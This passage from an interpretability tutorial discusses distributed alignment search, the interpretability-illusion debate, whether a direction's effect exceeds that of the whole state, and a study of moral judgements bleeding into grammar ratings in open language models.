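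Language could be disentangled from continent but not from country, and latitude could not be disentangled from longitude. The same pairs were difficult for all five supervised methods, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model. This need not be a fault in the model, because if an intervention makes it treat Paris as a Japanese city, "Japanese" is a sensible answer to the question about language. Attributes that depend on each other pose the same problem here as the number and total area of dots do in a stimulus set.

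Later benchmarks use similar interventions. CausalGym (2024) has 29 grammar tasks and measures how much a swap shifts the odds between two answers. MIB (2025) includes RAVEL's pairs, and a 2025 shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop extended it.

### When a swap works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the right output through a route that the network does not normally use. Their simplest example has three hidden units. For an input *x*, their values are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals *x*. The first unit is *disconnected* because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant* because it could affect the output but is always 0. The third carries the input to the output.

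Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, so the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Swapping along the diagonal between the first two units gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 5. In the second case, the third unit keeps its base value of 1, and the output changes because the swap uses variation in the disconnected first unit to switch on the dormant second unit.

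They found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small with unfinished sentences. In one, Mary and John go shopping, John hands over some milk, and the model has to name the person who receives it. The right answer is "Mary", and the model relies partly on which of the two names comes first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this order in two places: the hidden units of one layer, which earlier work had found to contribute little, and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then swapped the direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders. The table shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where more than 100% means that the wrong name came out ahead on average:

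| What they swapped | Hidden units of one layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the hidden units, most of the effect disappears when the disconnected part is removed, and copying the whole state slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues therefore call the apparent success an illusion. They accept the direction in the residual stream as faithful because it passes the same tests and closely matches the direction that later parts of the model respond to.

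*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the word "illusion". It argues that these effects are facts about distributed representations, and that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. Its example is the third unit of the small network. Part of that unit's direction is disconnected in the technical sense, because raising the third unit by 2 and lowering the second by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Without that part, the swap gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

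That result depends on not rescaling the part that remains, which is shorter than 1, even though the swap formula requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling it returns the output to 5, although Wu and colleagues write that this would make the loss larger. The illusory diagonal also gives 5 after rescaling, so the test cannot distinguish the two directions in this network, where the output is a single number. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the layer's output has 768 numbers.

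They object to the GPT-2 evidence because the swap in the hidden units changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% shift is large for one component, since several components normally contribute to the answer, and had also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. The random-weights result supports their main warning, because such a layer has not learned to represent the order of the names.

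### Comparing a part with the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz offer a more general check, which compares the effect of swapping a direction with the effect of copying the whole state at the same place. Copying the whole state involves no training, so it shows what the network itself passes on from there.

Swapping part of a state can change the output more than copying the whole state, if the rest of the difference moves the output the opposite way. Suppose changing the input moves a two-number state by (1, 0), and the output is the sum of the two numbers. Copying the whole state raises the output by 1. Swapping only the component along a direction 22.5 degrees from the first axis moves the state by (0.85, 0.35) and raises the output by 1.21. The swap has a larger effect because it also changes the second number, which the change in input did not affect.

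Training can select for such directions. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on 90 tasks in 14 language models. At the last state before the output, the usual training objective, which rewards a larger effect, produced directions with a larger effect than the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 cases. The typical effect was 1.6 to 3 times that of the whole state, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the whole state's effect instead, the median deviation from that effect was 3%.

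In one film review, copying the whole state at a verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about 10% of the effect of changing the entire input, while a DAS direction produced 86%. Most of the difference came from attention, the mechanism that controls how much information each position takes from the others. With attention fixed at its normal values, the direction's effect fell to 9%.

The average difference between two classes of input showed no such excess. Its total effect inside the models was 0.88 times that of the whole state over most of the tasks. This is a good reason to take directions from minimal pairs instead of training them on the output.

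A direction that has more effect than the whole state is not necessarily wrong. Makelov and colleagues accepted a residual-stream direction whose effect was 140.7%, against 123.6% for the whole state. The comparison shows how large an effect the network normally produces, but not whether the direction belongs to the attribute.

An intervention can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives an example in which the same change to a small network is harmless for one range of a context value but flips the output for another. Step 5 should therefore include varied prompts, not only those used to find the direction.

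### Morality and grammar in one study

*Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026) tests whether language models distinguish moral goodness from other kinds of goodness, such as grammatical correctness. It combines a crossed set of stimuli, internal measurements and an intervention.

They began with 17 sentences about actions that ranged from very immoral to very moral, and wrote four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, making 68 sentences in total. For example, the least grammatical version of "I donated my kidney to save a stranger's life" is "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes". One group of people rated the sentences for morality and another rated them for grammar, both from −10 to 10. The correlation between the average ratings was 0.05, so people judged grammar almost independently of morality.

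Many open models did not. The correlation was 0.46 in Qwen2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 in Gemma-2 9B. The influence ran in one direction, from morality to grammar. Qwen2.5 7B's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.05 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.74 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.43 with their moral ratings. It gave "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult" an average grammar rating of −3.77, although the sentence has no errors.

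Cho and colleagues found a direction for morality by taking the model's average internal state for 48 other sentences about good actions and subtracting the average for 48 about bad ones. They found a direction for grammar in the same way, using grammatically correct and incorrect sentences. They then projected the 68 sentences onto both directions, giving each sentence a position on a moral scale and on a grammatical one. In layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, the two positions correlated at 0.75. The moral position depended only on morality, but the grammatical position depended on both attributes.

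Layer 21 had the highest correlation of all the layers, so 0.75 is probably somewhat too high. The 68 sentences describe only 17 actions, so a bootstrap should resample the actions and keep the four versions of each together.

An alternative explanation is that the model gives lower ratings to anything unusual, including both immoral and ungrammatical sentences. The researchers tested this with *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds a text improbable. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity had a correlation of −0.589 with the grammar ratings but only −0.149 with the moral ratings. The paper gives the correlation between moral and grammar ratings after correction for perplexity as .0491, with *p* < 0.001. That must be a misprint, probably for .491, because a correlation of 0.05 in 68 sentences is far from significant, and the other correlations imply a value of about 0.47. In new versions of the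 sentences, which had similar perplexity at every level of grammar, the correlation between moral and grammar ratings was still 0.40.

Perplexity therefore does not explain the result, but unpleasantness might. Selling fake cancer medicine, for example, is both immoral and distressing to read about. The researchers checked that their moral direction did not follow the size of animals, the temperature of US states or the wetness of weather, but these checks do not test for unpleasantness. The researchers could test for it using sentences about sad events that are nobody's fault.

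In the last step, Cho and colleagues removed the moral direction. This did not reliably change the moral ratings, so they reversed the direction instead, one layer at a time. Reversing it in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's from 0.92 to 0.68, which confirms that the direction affects moral judgements. The same reversal brought the model's grammar ratings closer to people's, although the size of the effect varied between layers. Ratings of unrelated attributes, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently.

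This is good evidence that the model uses moral information when it rates grammar, but weaker evidence that the direction contains all of that information. Suppose morality adds 4 points to the grammar rating of a good action and takes 4 from that of a bad one. If the whole bias came through this direction, reversing the direction would take 4 points from good actions and add 4 to bad ones, so the ratings would be just as distorted. If only half the bias came through it, removing the direction would leave a bias of 2 points and reversing it would leave none. The improvement after reversal therefore suggests that part of the bias comes from outside this direction, which would also help to explain why removal alone was unreliable.

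A second set of 68 sentences crossed morality with price by adding an irrelevant object, such as a cheap or an expensive watch, to each scene. On these sentences, the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's moral and economic ratings was 0.73. Reversing the moral direction raised the correlation between its economic ratings and the real prices from 0.20 to as much as 0.55. The directions were also correlated in versions of three models without instruction training, so instruction training is not needed to produce the overlap.

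### When an intervention changes nothing

An intervention can leave the output unchanged even when the network uses the attribute. Suppose a network stores two copies of shape, each 0 for a circle and 1 for a square, and outputs "square" if either copy is above 0.5. If the input is a square, setting one copy to 0 has no effect because the other copy is still 1. But setting one copy to 1 when the input is a circle changes the output to "square". The experimenter should swap in both directions, and change several locations together if changing one has no effect.

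Real networks can also compensate. Makelov and colleagues point to earlier work in which later components of a language model, normally inactive, took over when researchers disabled an earlier one. These are the main possibilities to check:

| Possible reason for no effect | Check |
|---|---|
| Another layer or position holds a copy | Change the likely locations together |
| Later components compensate | Hold them at their normal values during the intervention |
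| The direction misses part of the attribute | Copy the whole state from a minimal pair |
| The change is too small | Compare it with the natural difference between two values |
| The network used the attribute earlier | Intervene at earlier layers and at the word that introduces the attribute |
| The chosen output does not depend on the attribute | Ask a question whose answer does |
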